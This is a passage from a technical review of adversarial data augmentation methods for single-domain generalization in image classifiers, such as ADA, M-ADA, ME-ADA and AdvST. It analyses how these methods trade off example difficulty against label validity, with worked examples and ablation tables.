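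A network has no need to train on changes that it ignores at every size, but $J$ describes only small changes around the current picture. A ReLU that outputs zero for a black or dark grey background may switch on for a bright one. The slope at the MNIST digit is then zero, so the search cannot detect that a large change of background would cause trouble. Qiao and colleagues address this gap with a separate term that pushes pictures away from the source in pixel space.

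### The features belong to the network being trained

The penalty measures how far an example moves in the feature space of the network that ADA is trying to correct. It therefore discourages changes to whatever the network uses, including shortcuts, but does little to prevent changes that barely affect the features. For example, if the network has learned to use the black background of MNIST, changing the background increases the penalty. Closing a loop in a digit adds little to the penalty if the network's features barely respond to it.

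How strongly the penalty protects a shortcut depends on where the shortcut sits in the network. Suppose the layers below the last one multiply a style value $s$ by $a$, and the final layer multiplies the result by $w$. Predictions then depend on $a$ and $w$ only through their product $aw$. For large $\gamma$, the worst-case move changes the feature in proportion to $w/\gamma$, and so changes the style in proportion to $w/(\gamma a)$. A network with $a=1$ and $w=3$ makes the same predictions as one with $a=3$ and $w=1$, but its altered pictures move nine times as far in style. No difference in behaviour or meaning justifies this gap, which arises because the penalty on a given style change is larger when the lower layers amplify style more.

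According to Tramèr and colleagues, Sabour and colleagues (2016) and Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) showed that the feature layers of ordinary networks are often excessively invariant, meaning that they respond too little to changes that matter. Two pictures of different classes can then have nearly identical features, so the feature penalty for moving from one to the other is small. This endangers ADA's labels less than it might seem to, because a change that doesn't affect the features doesn't raise the loss either, so the search doesn't favour it. ADA is more likely to make a label wrong by changing features that the network does use, such as the open left side of a 3.

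### Movement adds up over rounds

ADA measures distance from where the example starts each round, so several short moves incur a smaller total penalty than one long move. Suppose a picture moves by $r$ in the same feature direction in each of four rounds, and the features keep their meaning between rounds. It ends up $4r$ away, with a total penalty of $4\cdot\tfrac{\gamma}{2}r^2=2\gamma r^2$. A single move of $4r$ would incur a penalty of $8\gamma r^2$, four times as much.

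How much the changes accumulate depends on where each round starts. Under Volpi and colleagues' formula, every picture in the fourth augmented domain has gone through four searches. Under the random drawing in their algorithm listing, the average is only 2.08. One picture in 24 has gone through all four, because it must descend from the third domain (probability 1/4), then the second (1/3), then the first (1/2).

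Movement accumulates across rounds, which partly undoes the limit on it and may be one reason more rounds gave better digit accuracy. Accumulation also removes any guarantee of valid labels that a cautious $\gamma$ might have offered. If a label stays valid for two units of movement in some direction, four moves of 0.6 in that direction total 2.4 and invalidate it, although each move looks safe on its own.

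### A classifier with two features

To see how label validity limits movement, suppose each picture has a *core* value and a *style* value. Its true class is A if the core value is positive and B otherwise, regardless of style. A linear classifier computes the score $w_1\cdot\text{core}+w_2\cdot\text{style}$ and predicts A if the score is positive. We start with a class A picture that has a core value of 2 and a style value of 0.

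The loss rises fastest in the direction opposite to the weights, so a step of length $t\lVert w\rVert$ lowers the core value by $tw_1$ and the style value by $tw_2$. The true class changes when the core value reaches 0, at $t=2/w_1$. By then the style has shifted by

$$\frac{2w_2}{w_1}.$$

The largest style shift that preserves the label is 0.67 when the weights are 3 on core and 1 on style, and 6 when they are 1 on core and 3 on style.

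A hard example is useful if the network gets it wrong and its label is still right. Both networks first err at a style shift of 0.60, where the score is zero. The first network therefore has useful examples only between 0.60 and 0.67, and the second between 0.60 and 6. The table also shows where gradient ascent stops for two values of $\gamma$, with the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ and the usual penalty.

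| | Weights (3, 1) | Weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Style shift at which the network errs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Style shift at which the true class changes | 0.67 | 6.00 |
| Stopping point for $\gamma=1.9$ | core 2.00, style shift 0.00 | core 1.50, style shift 1.50 |
| Stopping point for $\gamma=0.5$ | core 1.98, style shift 0.01 | core 0.00, style shift 6.00 |

For the style-reliant network, $\gamma=1.9$ works well because the altered picture keeps its class, yet the network gives the right answer a probability of only 5%. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.5 takes the picture up to the class border. For the core-reliant network, the search stalls almost immediately at both values, because the network is confident and the loss is nearly flat. At $\gamma=0.5$ there is a second, higher peak far away, at a core value of −4, where the picture plainly belongs to class B but keeps the label A. No value of $\gamma$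 puts a peak between 0.60 and 0.67. The search either leaves the picture as it was or, if it reaches the far peak, produces a mislabeled one.

In this example, ADA is therefore most useful to a network that relies on the wrong feature. As training shifts weight from the style feature to the core feature, the range of valid hard examples narrows, and increases in loss come mostly from moving an input in the direction that changes its class.

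If the search moves only along the style axis, the core value stays at 2 and the label stays valid at any distance. The core-reliant network makes an error once the style has shifted by 6, nine times further than the unconfined search can go before the label becomes invalid. The only remaining limit is realism, since at some point the picture stops resembling anything. Label validity therefore limits movement when the direction mixes class with style, as the loss gradient does whenever the network uses both. The style axis is hard to find in a real network because nobody has labelled the features as core or style.

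### Small changes that alter the class

The example assumes that a picture can change class within the distance a method allows. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST with human judges. In what they call a *sensitivity-based adversarial example*, a small change to a picture changes the network's answer but not the true class. In an *invariance-based adversarial example*, it changes the true class but not the network's answer. The second idea comes from Jacobsen and colleagues, whose definition doesn't limit the size of the change but requires an intermediate feature layer to stay the same. Their definition matters directly for ADA because the original and changed pictures have different classes but zero distance between them in that layer.

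To make these examples automatically, Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted training digits from other classes, then picked the one closest in pixels to the test digit. One version of the attack changes as few pixels as possible by grouping the differing pixels into clusters and copying only some of the clusters into the test digit. The other version may change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limits.

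Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the labellers chose the same new class.

| Digits | Share with a new class, according to the judges |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% |
| Few pixels changed, automatic | 55% |
| Every pixel within 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| Every pixel within 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel within 0.4, automatic | 37% |
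| Every pixel within 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The successful few-pixel attacks changed 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The judges were reliable, since all of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

Networks trained to resist small changes did badly on the successful attacks. With pixel changes of up to 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with the judges' new label 33% of the time, while a network trained against changes of that size never agreed. On the few-pixel attacks, the two networks agreed with the judges 80% and 56% of the time. These percentages come from few pictures, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks and found that those trained against larger changes agreed with the judges less often.

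The clearest case is a defence by Zhang and colleagues (2019) with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of MNIST test digits, the network's answer provably matches the original label under any pixel changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic examples at that size, the network matched the original label 96% of the time and the judges' label 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 handmade examples, it matched the judges' label only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it covers many pictures that no longer show the digit their original label names.

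Training against small changes keeps the old labels on altered pictures, as ADA does, so these results show what a network learns when some of those labels are wrong. The results do not measure how often ADA's labels are wrong. Tramèr and colleagues measured changes by pixel distance and used only MNIST, because researchers had not managed to train strongly robust networks on other image sets. They do give examples of the same mismatch in photographs, such as a pineapple pasted over a goldfinch, which changes the picture by as much, in straight-line pixel distance, as random noise that leaves the bird easy to recognise.

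You can't detect this damage from ordinary test accuracy. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so even an unlimited number of them might include nothing like the altered digits. A network can therefore treat everything near a 3 as a 3 and still score 99% on clean digits, which is what all the networks in this comparison scored. This is a problem for single-domain generalization, where held-out source images are the only data available for choosing $\gamma$.

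### When the uncertainty set admits too much

Critics of Wasserstein methods argue that the uncertainty set contains too many distributions, some unlike any real domain, and that guarding against all of them makes a classifier overcautious. Xu and colleagues credit Hu and colleagues (2018) with showing that an overly flexible set can limit these methods in classification.

One feature is enough to see how this happens. Let two equally common classes sit at core values of 2 and −2, and let the cost of a move be its length. With an average budget of 2, the search can move every example to 0. If the classifier gives class A a probability $p$ at that point, its average loss is

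$$-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p),$$

which is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. No classifier can do better against this set. One that answers "50% A, 50% B" for every picture has a loss of exactly 0.69 on every distribution, so it is an optimal solution to the worst-case problem. A perfect classifier for the source existed, and worst-case training has no reason to prefer it to one that never commits to an answer. The caution comes from examples at 0, whose labels no human could confirm.

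Worst-case training can also make a network rely on the wrong feature. Tramèr and colleagues construct a case in which the core feature is always 0.5 or −0.5 and gives the true class, while a second feature is 1 or −1. In one setting of their model, the second feature matches the class about 95% of the time in the cleaned-up training data, but only 50.5% of the time in the wider world. If every feature may change by up to 0.99, the search can flip the sign of the core feature but not of the second one. Under attack, a network that relies on the core feature then fails completely, while one that relies on the second feature keeps about 95% accuracy. Worst-case training therefore favours the second network, which does little better than chance in the wider world. Tramèr and colleagues suspect something similar in MNIST, where the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8 and survives large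 changes.

The proposed remedies shrink the set by adding information. Xu and colleagues list remedies that use unlabelled data (Frogner and colleagues, 2019), the geometry of the data (Liu and colleagues, on stable adversarial training) and its topology (Qiao and Peng, 2023). In the one-feature case, unlabelled examples would help if none lay near 0, because a search restricted to distributions that resemble them could no longer concentrate both classes there. In single-domain generalization, suitable examples are hard to find, because unlabelled source pictures would tie the search to the source and unlabelled target pictures would turn the task into domain adaptation.

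Geometry can help by making some directions more expensive than others. Return to the classifier with core and style features, and multiply the squared cost of core movement by $a$ and that of style movement by $b$. The worst-case direction becomes $(w_1/a,\,w_2/b)$, and the largest style shift before the class changes becomes

$$\frac{2w_2}{w_1}\cdot\frac{a}{b}.$$

Penalizing core movement ten times as heavily lets the network with weights (3, 1) shift the style by 6.7 instead of 0.67. An infinite penalty on core movement restricts the search to the style axis. But choosing the ratio $a/b$ requires knowing which features define the class, and a single source domain may not supply that knowledge. If a shortcut holds in every source picture, the source data alone can't separate it from the core. Tramèr and colleagues got a partial benefit from such prior knowledge. They combined training against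 pixel changes with small rotations and shifts that they knew preserved the class, and the networks agreed with the judges more often. Even with this addition, networks trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

### A bound that contains both costs

A theorem by Xu and colleagues puts the two sides of the conflict into one inequality. It concerns PAPT++, which searches among the outputs of an image generator. For each class $k$, the uncertainty set $B_k(\delta)$ contains the distributions that the generator can produce while its error on a set of reference pictures stays below a tolerance $\delta$. Let $R_k(f;P)$ be the average loss of the classifier $f$ on pictures from $P$ under the label $k$, let $\pi_k$ be the share of class $k$ in the target domain, and let $L_{\max}$ be an upper limit on the loss. Then the average loss on the target satisfies

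$$R_T(f)\ \le\ \sum_k\pi_k\sup_{P\in B_k(\delta)}R_k(f;P)\;+\;L_{\max}\sum_k\pi_k\,\rho_k.$$

The worst-case term is the highest loss within the sets. The coverage term accounts for target pictures that the sets miss. It uses $\rho_k$, an upper bound on the *total variation distance* between the distribution of the target's class-$k$ pictures and the nearest distribution in $B_k(\delta)$. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

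The proof uses the fact that if two distributions differ by $\rho$ in total variation, the average of a loss between 0 and $L_{\max}$ differs by at most $L_{\max}\rho$ between them. So the target loss for a class is at most the loss on the nearest distribution in the set plus $L_{\max}\rho_k$. The loss on that nearest distribution is at most the worst case over the set.

Raising $\delta$ enlarges every set. The nearest distribution can only get closer, so the coverage term cannot rise. The maximum runs over more distributions, so the worst-case term cannot fall. Retraining the classifier doesn't remove this conflict, because enlarging the set never lowers the best achievable worst-case loss. Suppose the loss cannot exceed 5. A narrow set with a worst-case loss of 0.4 and $\rho=0.9$ gives a bound of 4.9. A wider set with a worst-case loss of 1.5 and $\rho=0.3$ gives a bound of 3.0. A set that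 contains everything has $\rho=0$ but a worst-case loss of 5, so its bound is 5.

The worst-case term introduces invalid labels because it favors pictures with high loss. If the set for "dog" includes pictures of horses, a classifier that correctly answers "horse" has a high loss on them. Xu and colleagues showed this effect on PACS by comparing their full method with a version without the search for high loss and a version without the constraint that ties the generator to its reference pictures. They measured class consistency as the share of generated pictures that CLIP, a separate image-and-text model, assigns to the intended class, and difficulty as the loss of an independent network.

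| Version | Difficulty | Class consistency | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search for high loss | 6.05 | 93.1% | 72.67% |
| Full method | 6.70 | 87.5% | 73.43% |
| No reference constraint | 7.30 | 61.8% | 70.65% |

Accuracy is slightly higher when the examples are harder but a little less consistent, and lower when they are much less consistent. The increase is only 0.76 points, and CLIP may reject some pictures that a human would accept, so the drop in accuracy without the consistency constraint is the more certain result.

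The bound is a weak guarantee. A classifier that gives all seven PACS classes equal probability has a loss of $\log 7\approx1.95$ on every image. The independent network's average loss on the full method's pictures was 6.70, so $L_{\max}$ for that network is at least 6.70, and the coverage term alone exceeds 1.95 once $\rho$ passes 0.29. Generated sketches may look much like real ones, but $\rho$ is still close to 1 if some detector can reliably tell them apart, because total variation doesn't measure how similar the images are.

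The reference constraint doesn't guarantee valid labels either. Xu and colleagues prove that the constraint limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference distribution to the generated one. This direction of the divergence penalises the generator for failing to cover the references, but barely restricts what else it produces. A generator that draws half its pictures from the reference distribution and makes arbitrary pictures otherwise has a divergence of at most $\log2$, or 0.69.

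In practice, the search also stops before reaching the true worst case, and the method generates only finitely many pictures. Xu and colleagues add a term to the bound for each. The extended bound applies to the classifier that guided the search. Once that classifier has trained on the generated pictures, they may no longer be hard for it, so a low loss on them doesn't show that its new worst-case loss is low.

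The bound alone does not determine the best $\delta$, because $\rho_k$ and the class shares $\pi_k$ depend on the target distribution. Even a rough estimate of $\rho_k$ requires target pictures. For example, one could train a detector to separate generated pictures from real target pictures of the same class. If it is right 95% of the time on an even mixture, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.9. But anyone with labelled target pictures could measure the classifier's accuracy on them directly.

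## What happens when the constraint is loosened?

A gradient search can still be used to move altered images further from the source. M-ADA, from Qiao and colleagues, keeps ADA's feature penalty and adds a reward for moving away from the source. *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Data Augmentation for Improved Generalization and Robustness* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces ME-ADA, which rewards images that make the network's predictions uncertain. Both methods beat ADA by several points on the distant digit domains, but neither checks whether the altered images still match their labels.

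### A reward for unfamiliar pictures

M-ADA moves each copy uphill on

$$\ell(\theta;x,y)-\gamma\,c_\theta(x,x_0)+\beta\,\lVert x-V(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

The first two terms are ADA's loss and feature penalty. In the third, $V$ is an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The digit version compresses 3,072 pixel values into 20 numbers. After training on MNIST, it can rebuild white strokes on black but tends to do badly on other pictures. The *reconstruction error*, which is the squared difference between a picture and its rebuilt version, therefore roughly measures how unfamiliar the picture is. Maximising this error pushes the copy away from the source in pixels, while the penalty pulls it back in features.

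Qiao and colleagues use a *Wasserstein autoencoder*, which is also trained to make its compressed codes follow a fixed probability distribution. They compare it with simpler rewards. The figures are percent accuracies, averaged over the four digit targets and over the corruptions at highest severity.

| Reward for leaving the source | Digits | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.43 | 61.92 |
| Pixel distance from the original | 55.71 | 62.03 |
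| Ordinary autoencoder | 58.67 | 63.34 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder | 59.49 | 65.59 |

Rewarding plain pixel distance achieves almost nothing, and its gradient may explain why. The gradient of $\lVert x-x_0\rVert_2^2$ is $2(x-x_0)$, which is zero at the first step and afterwards points along the movement so far, so it mostly lengthens whatever move the loss has started. ADA's gradient has no component in directions that the features ignore, and this reward can't add one. Reconstruction error has a nonzero gradient from the first step, because no autoencoder reconstructs an image perfectly, so it can change even a background that the network's features ignore.

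The reward also changes which labelling errors are likely. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits can rebuild a clean 8, so turning a 3 into a clean 8 brings little reward, while turning it into an image that shows no digit may bring a lot. The third term may therefore make a copy less likely to end up in another class and more likely to end up in none.

Qiao and colleagues write that they freeze the autoencoder after training it on the source, but their algorithm listing retrains it on each new augmented domain. From the second round on, a frozen autoencoder still rewards only distance from MNIST, so every round may push images in similar directions. Retraining teaches the autoencoder to reconstruct the earlier augmented images as well, which favours changes that no previous round has made.

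### Close in features, far in pixels

Qiao and colleagues derive the objective from a worst case over a new uncertainty set,

$$\{P:\ W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho,\quad W_d(P,P_0)\ge\eta\}.$$

$W_c$ is the Wasserstein distance computed on features, and $W_d$ is the one computed on pixels. The set contains the distributions at most $\rho$ away from the source in features and at least $\eta$ away in pixels. Replacing the two limits with weighted terms in the objective penalizes feature distance and rewards pixel distance.

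This describes the aim well, but the derivation has gaps. Qiao and colleagues state that the problem splits into one search per picture, as ADA's does, but when distance is rewarded, the split gives only an upper bound. Suppose the search turns the copy of each of two 3s into the other original. The per-picture search counts the full pixel distance for both, but the distribution is unchanged, so $W_d$ is zero. The implementation departs further from the theory by using reconstruction error, which does not measure distance from the starting picture.

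The reward also makes the worst case harder to find. The guarantee of Sinha and colleagues requires a penalty strong enough to leave the objective with a single peak, and a reward that grows with the square of the distance counteracts that penalty. Qiao and colleagues set the penalty weight to 1 and the reward weight to 2,000. The ratio alone is weak evidence that the single-peak condition fails, because the two terms have different units, but the paper does not establish that the condition holds.

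The set also excludes the source distribution. A network could do well on every distribution in the set and badly on plain MNIST, so training has to include the original images.

### The meta-learning loop

Volpi and colleagues used an ensemble of networks. Qiao and colleagues instead train a single network by *meta-learning*, which here means judging a training step on the source domain by its effect on the augmented domains. Each iteration has three parts.

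1. Compute the source loss and take a trial step, $\hat\theta=\theta-\alpha\nabla\ell_S(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate.
2. Compute the loss of the trial weights $\hat\theta$ on every augmented domain.
3. Return to $\theta$ and update it with the gradient of $\ell_S(\theta)+\sum_k\ell_k(\hat\theta)$, where $\ell_k$ is the loss on augmented domain $k$.

For a small trial step,

$$\ell_k(\hat\theta)\approx\ell_k(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla\ell_S(\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell_k(\theta).$$

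The first part is ordinary training on augmented images. The second favours weights where a gradient step that helps on the source domain also helps on the augmented domain. On digits, $\alpha$ is 0.0001, so unless the gradients are large, the loop differs little from training on all the images pooled together.

Meta-learning raises average digit accuracy by a modest 0.94 points, mostly because accuracy on USPS rises from 76.12% to 78.53%. The single meta-learned network, with 4.5 million weights, reaches 59.5%, while an ADA ensemble with 31.9 million weights reaches 55.8%.

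### What the ablation separates

An *ablation* removes one component of a method at a time. Qiao and colleagues report the following accuracies for networks trained on 10,000 MNIST digits.

| Version | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.83 | 52.72 | 39.65 | 76.94 | 49.29 |
| ADA | 35.51 | 60.41 | 45.32 | 77.26 | 54.62 |
| M-ADA without the reconstruction reward | 37.33 | 61.43 | 45.58 | 77.37 | 55.43 |
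| M-ADA without the feature penalty | 41.36 | 67.28 | 47.94 | 78.22 | 58.70 |
| M-ADA without meta-learning | 41.45 | 67.86 | 48.76 | 76.12 | 58.55 |
| Full M-ADA | 42.55 | 67.94 | 48.95 | 78.53 | 59.49 |

The reconstruction reward adds 4.1 points and the feature penalty adds 0.8. On this evidence, pushing images away from the source matters much more than keeping their features close to it. The 0.8-point gain may even be due to chance. The table doesn't include the spread over repeated runs, but *Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Qiao and Peng, 2021) reports a spread of 0.7 points in average digit accuracy for a successor method.

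The ablation doesn't show that the semantic consistency constraint is nearly useless, because nobody checked the labels of the altered images. The small change in target accuracy could have any of three explanations. Most labels may have stayed valid without the penalty, since the fixed number of ascent steps also limits how far the images move. Many labels may have been wrong both with and without it. Or removing the penalty may have made some labels wrong while moving the other images usefully further, with the two effects nearly cancelling.

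The corruption results show more clearly what kind of change the reconstruction reward adds. The comparison below averages the figures that Qiao and colleagues list for five kinds of blur and four kinds of noise at the highest severity.

| Version | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5 | 32.8 |
| M-ADA without the reconstruction reward | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Full M-ADA | 60.5 | 55.9 |

Without the reconstruction reward, M-ADA beats ERM by more than 20 points on noise but falls slightly below it on blur. Adding the reward improves blur results by 11 points and noise results only a little. Loss gradients tend to make faint, fine-grained changes that resemble noise, which fits these results. The reward seems to add broader changes.

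The size of the gain on SVHN depends on the set-up. In a separate experiment on adapting to a few target images, Qiao and colleagues trained M-ADA on all the MNIST training images. Before any adaptation, it scored 36.61% on SVHN, almost six points below its score in the ablation and about the same as the version without the reward. They do not explain the difference.

### How far the pictures move, and when accuracy falls

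Qiao and colleagues measured a Wasserstein distance between the source and augmented domains of 0.032 without the reconstruction reward and 0.078 with it. This is an increase of 144%, but they report it as a 58.9% improvement because they divide the increase by the larger figure. They don't give the distance from MNIST to SVHN or any other real target on the same scale, so we can't tell how much of that gap the 0.078 shift covers.

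Moving the augmented images further from the source eventually stops helping. Accuracy peaks at three augmented domains and keeps falling as more are added, whereas Volpi and colleagues' digit averages for ADA were still rising in the fourth round. Accuracy also peaks at a reward weight of 2,000 and is slightly lower at higher weights. The best weight for the feature penalty is 1, and larger weights lower accuracy because they keep the altered images too close to the source.

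In their appendix, Qiao and colleagues suggest that distance from the source data grows with each round until too many rounds "break down the constraint of semantic consistency". This is expected if moving examples further makes their labels less likely to remain valid, and M-ADA's longer moves would reach the limit in fewer rounds. But they also suggest that too many adversarial examples make training unstable, and target accuracy alone can't separate the two causes.

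They chose all three settings by the best classification accuracy and do not mention using a validation set to do so. If the curves come from the target domains, as the digit ablation results do, the full method had an advantage over the ablated versions, which they did not retune.

### Searching for pictures that leave the network unsure

ME-ADA needs no autoencoder. It is motivated by the *information bottleneck*, the principle that good features keep what predicts the label and discard the rest of the picture. *Mutual information*, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much information the features $Z$ carry about the picture $X$. Zhao and colleagues argue that a high value means the network has failed to compress the input, and that networks often generalise badly in such cases. The search should therefore produce pictures with high $I(X;Z)$, and training should then lower it. They approximate this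 lowering with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights.

Nobody can compute $I(X;Z)$ for a large network, so Zhao and colleagues use a lower bound. The predicted class $\hat Y$ depends on the picture only through the features, and so can't carry more information about the picture than they do:

$$I(X;Z)\ \ge\ I(X;\hat Y)=H(\hat Y)-H(\hat Y\mid X)=H(\hat Y).$$

$H$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for a sure outcome and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. The last step holds because a fixed network gives each picture one class, which leaves no uncertainty once the picture is known. Zhao and colleagues then estimate $H(\hat Y)$ by the average over pictures of

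$$h(x)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the softmax probability of class $j$. The search climbs $\ell+\lambda h-\gamma c_\theta$, with $\lambda=10$ on digits. At $\lambda=0$ it is ADA.

Estimating $H(\hat Y)$ by the average of $h$ undermines the derivation. If a network classifies ten equally common digits correctly and with certainty, $H(\hat Y)$ is at its maximum, $\log10\approx2.30$, but the average of $h$ is zero. If the network gives every class equal probability on every picture, the average of $h$ is 2.30, but the predictions contain no information about the picture. For a class drawn at random from the softmax probabilities, the average of $h$ is exactly $H(\hat Y\mid X)$, which the derivation sets to zero. So raising $h$ need not raise the bound, and the entropy term is better understood as a heuristic for finding pictures on which the network's predictions are uncertain.

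Its effect shows in the earlier two-class example, where the picture starts 1 unit from the network's decision boundary. With the same feature cost as before, the exact maximum lies at these distances from the starting point.

| Penalty weight $\gamma$ | ADA | With the entropy term, $\lambda=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.99 | 1.05 |

Entropy peaks at the network's decision boundary, where both classes have probability 0.5. Under a strong penalty, the entropy term moves the image 18 times further than ADA would. Under a weak one, it stops the image soon after it crosses the boundary. This should make the result less sensitive to $\gamma$, and it reduces the risk of moving a 3 far into the region of the 8s. But where the network's boundary coincides with the true border between classes, the search produces images that a human would find ambiguous, and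 training assigns each of them its original label with full confidence.

Zhao and colleagues ran every digit comparison ten times, which makes their ablation more reliable than M-ADA's. The averages below are calculated from their four domain scores.

| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 31.95 | 55.96 | 43.85 | 79.92 | 52.9 |
| ADA | 35.70 | 58.65 | 47.18 | 80.40 | 55.5 |
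| ME-ADA | 42.00 | 63.98 | 49.80 | 79.10 | 58.7 |
| ME-ADA, Bayesian network | 42.56 | 63.27 | 50.39 | 81.04 | 59.3 |

The entropy term adds 3.2 points on average. The gain on SVHN is more than seven times its standard error, too large to plausibly be due to chance. On USPS, the term lowers the score by 1.3 points, about twice the standard error, which puts ME-ADA below ERM. The method in the last row replaces fixed weights with a probability distribution over weights and averages the entropy over draws from it. Zhao and colleagues attribute its small further gain to a better estimate of uncertainty.

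M-ADA's 59.5% and ME-ADA's 58.7% do not rank the two methods, because the ERM baselines differ by more than three points.

Adding the entropy term improved on ADA by 2.4 to 7.1 points on corrupted photographs, across all four network designs and both the 10-class and 100-class sets. Zhao and colleagues report that the gains are mainly on high-frequency changes, which affect fine detail. Accuracy drops slightly compared with ERM under fog and changes in brightness or contrast, which alter a picture broadly. The entropy term seems to strengthen ADA where gradient search was already suited to the shift.

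The term also adds a hyperparameter, $\lambda$. On PACS, Zhao and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ when the target was art or photographs and $\lambda=100$ when it was cartoons or sketches, a choice that requires knowing the target in advance.

### Learned noise and softer labels

The 2021 extension of M-ADA, introduced by Qiao and Peng, drops both the pixel search and the autoencoder. *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* (Peng, Qiao and Zhao, 2021) presents it alongside the original. A small auxiliary network adds random noise to the classifier's early features. It learns the mean and spread of that noise to raise the loss, subject to the familiar penalty on movement in the late features. The spread is the "uncertainty" in the method's name.

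The extension also changes the label, which ADA, M-ADA and ME-ADA never do. It blends the original features with the noisy ones, and blends the original label in the same proportion with a version that is sometimes softened. If the softened label assigns 0.9 to the true class and the blend is half and half, the final label assigns 0.95 to the true class and about 0.006 to each of the nine other digits. The model is therefore trained to be less confident on some altered examples. But the softening spreads probability evenly over the other classes, so if noise has made a 3 look like an 8, the label still assigns the same weight to 8 as to 1.

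Average digit accuracy increases from 59.49% to 61.31%, with about a quarter fewer parameters and 30% less training time. The net gain comes entirely from SYN, which rises from 48.95% to 57.14%. SVHN improves by 0.8 points, while MNIST-M and USPS fall by 0.6 and 1.1 points.

Qiao and Peng removed or replaced the parts one at a time.

| Version | Digits | CIFAR-10-C, highest severity |
|---|---|---|
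| Full method | 61.3 | 70.2 |
| Noise with fixed mean and spread | 51.0 | 64.0 |
| Learned shift without randomness | 59.7 | 67.0 |
| No blending of features and labels | 60.6 | 67.4 |
| No search for high loss | 51.8 | 60.0 |
| No meta-learning | 60.9 | 68.7 |

Learning the noise to raise the loss, rather than keeping it fixed, adds about ten points on both corrupted photographs and digits. The fixed-noise version is a weak control, though, because nobody tuned its noise strength. Blending adds 2.8 points on the photographs but only 0.7 on the digits, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

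The trade-off between varying the examples and preserving their meaning remains. Raising the weight on the feature penalty from 1 to 10 sharply lowers digit accuracy, which Qiao and Peng attribute to the augmented examples staying too similar to the source. Adding noise to deeper layers also failed on CIFAR-10, "mainly due to its large effect on the semantic feature", so they added it only to the first layer. They chose the penalty weight by average accuracy on the four unseen digit domains, so 61.3% is an optimistic figure for a single-domain method.

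At test time, Qiao and Peng compare the learned spread on a new domain with its value on the source. A large relative difference suggests that the new domain is unfamiliar to the classifier. This measure agreed with a standard Bayesian estimate that needs 30 passes through the network, and it took about a tenth of the computing time. However, it applies to the test domain and doesn't show whether a particular training label has become wrong.

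### Evidence about the labels

Peng and colleagues explicitly assume that the label stays correct if the ascent step is small enough, but small steps can add up to a large change.

Qiao and Peng come closest to checking whether the altered images keep their meaning. They mapped the learned noise on MNIST and found most of it in the background, where it would not alter the digit. This is encouraging, but MNIST is the easiest case because a plain background fills most of each image, and they don't report how many of the altered digits people could still read.

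None of the papers on M-ADA, its extension or ME-ADA reports how often human judges, or a separately trained classifier, agree with the original labels as the altered examples move further from the originals. Tramèr and colleagues collected human judgements, but of small pixel changes made to fool defended networks, and Xu and colleagues scored class consistency in pictures from an image generator. The test would be simple for M-ADA and ME-ADA, because both produce pictures that people could sort by distance and label. The extension alters features inside the network, so it produces no altered picture to show a judge.

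## Can the search be confined to changes that leave the class alone?

People can name many changes that leave a digit readable, such as a darker background, a small shift to the left or a blue tint. Several methods write each change as a function with a few adjustable settings, then use the loss gradient to choose those settings rather than individual pixels.

In the earlier classifier with a core and a style feature, an altered picture kept its class at any distance as long as it moved only along the style axis. The difficulty was finding that axis. A list of transformations supplies such axes by hand. If $\tau(x;\omega)$ is the picture after a transformation with settings $\omega$, the chain rule gives

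$$\nabla_\omega\,\ell(\tau(x;\omega))=J_\tau^{\top}\,\nabla_{x}\ell,$$

where $J_\tau$ records how each pixel responds to each setting. The pixel gradient still drives the search, but only the part of it that lies along a listed change has any effect.

### Learning the settings of ordinary augmentations

*AdvST* (Zheng, Huai and Zhang, 2023) starts from 12 standard augmentations. Nine of them have learnable settings, 13 numbers in all, which control hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, inversion, sharpness, shear, translation, rotation, scale and solarizing (reversing tones). The other three even out the contrast, reduce the number of shades and hide part of the picture. AdvST draws values at random for functions with no usable gradient, so part of the change isn't adversarial.

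AdvST chains up to three different augmentations into one transformation. For example, changing the brightness and then the hue gives $\tau(x;\omega)=o_h(o_b(x;\omega_b);\omega_h)$. For each picture, the method picks a chain length, with each length equally likely, and then a chain of that length. The search adjusts at most seven numbers, for a chain of colour, shear and translation, compared with 3,072 pixel values in ADA's digit experiment.

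The objective closely resembles ADA's:

$$\min_\theta\max_\omega\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta;\tau(x;\omega),y)-\gamma\lVert g(\tau(x;\omega))-g(x)\rVert_2^2\big].$$

The average is over source pictures and sampled transformations, $g$ again gives the features of the network being trained, and $\gamma$ is the penalty weight. Zheng and colleagues include the penalty to stop the search from erasing everything in the picture. A variant, AdvST-ME, adds ME-ADA's entropy term to the search.

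Unlike ADA, AdvST starts every search from an original source picture, according to its algorithm listing. This matters for labels because changes can't build up over rounds, and the penalty always covers the full distance from the original.

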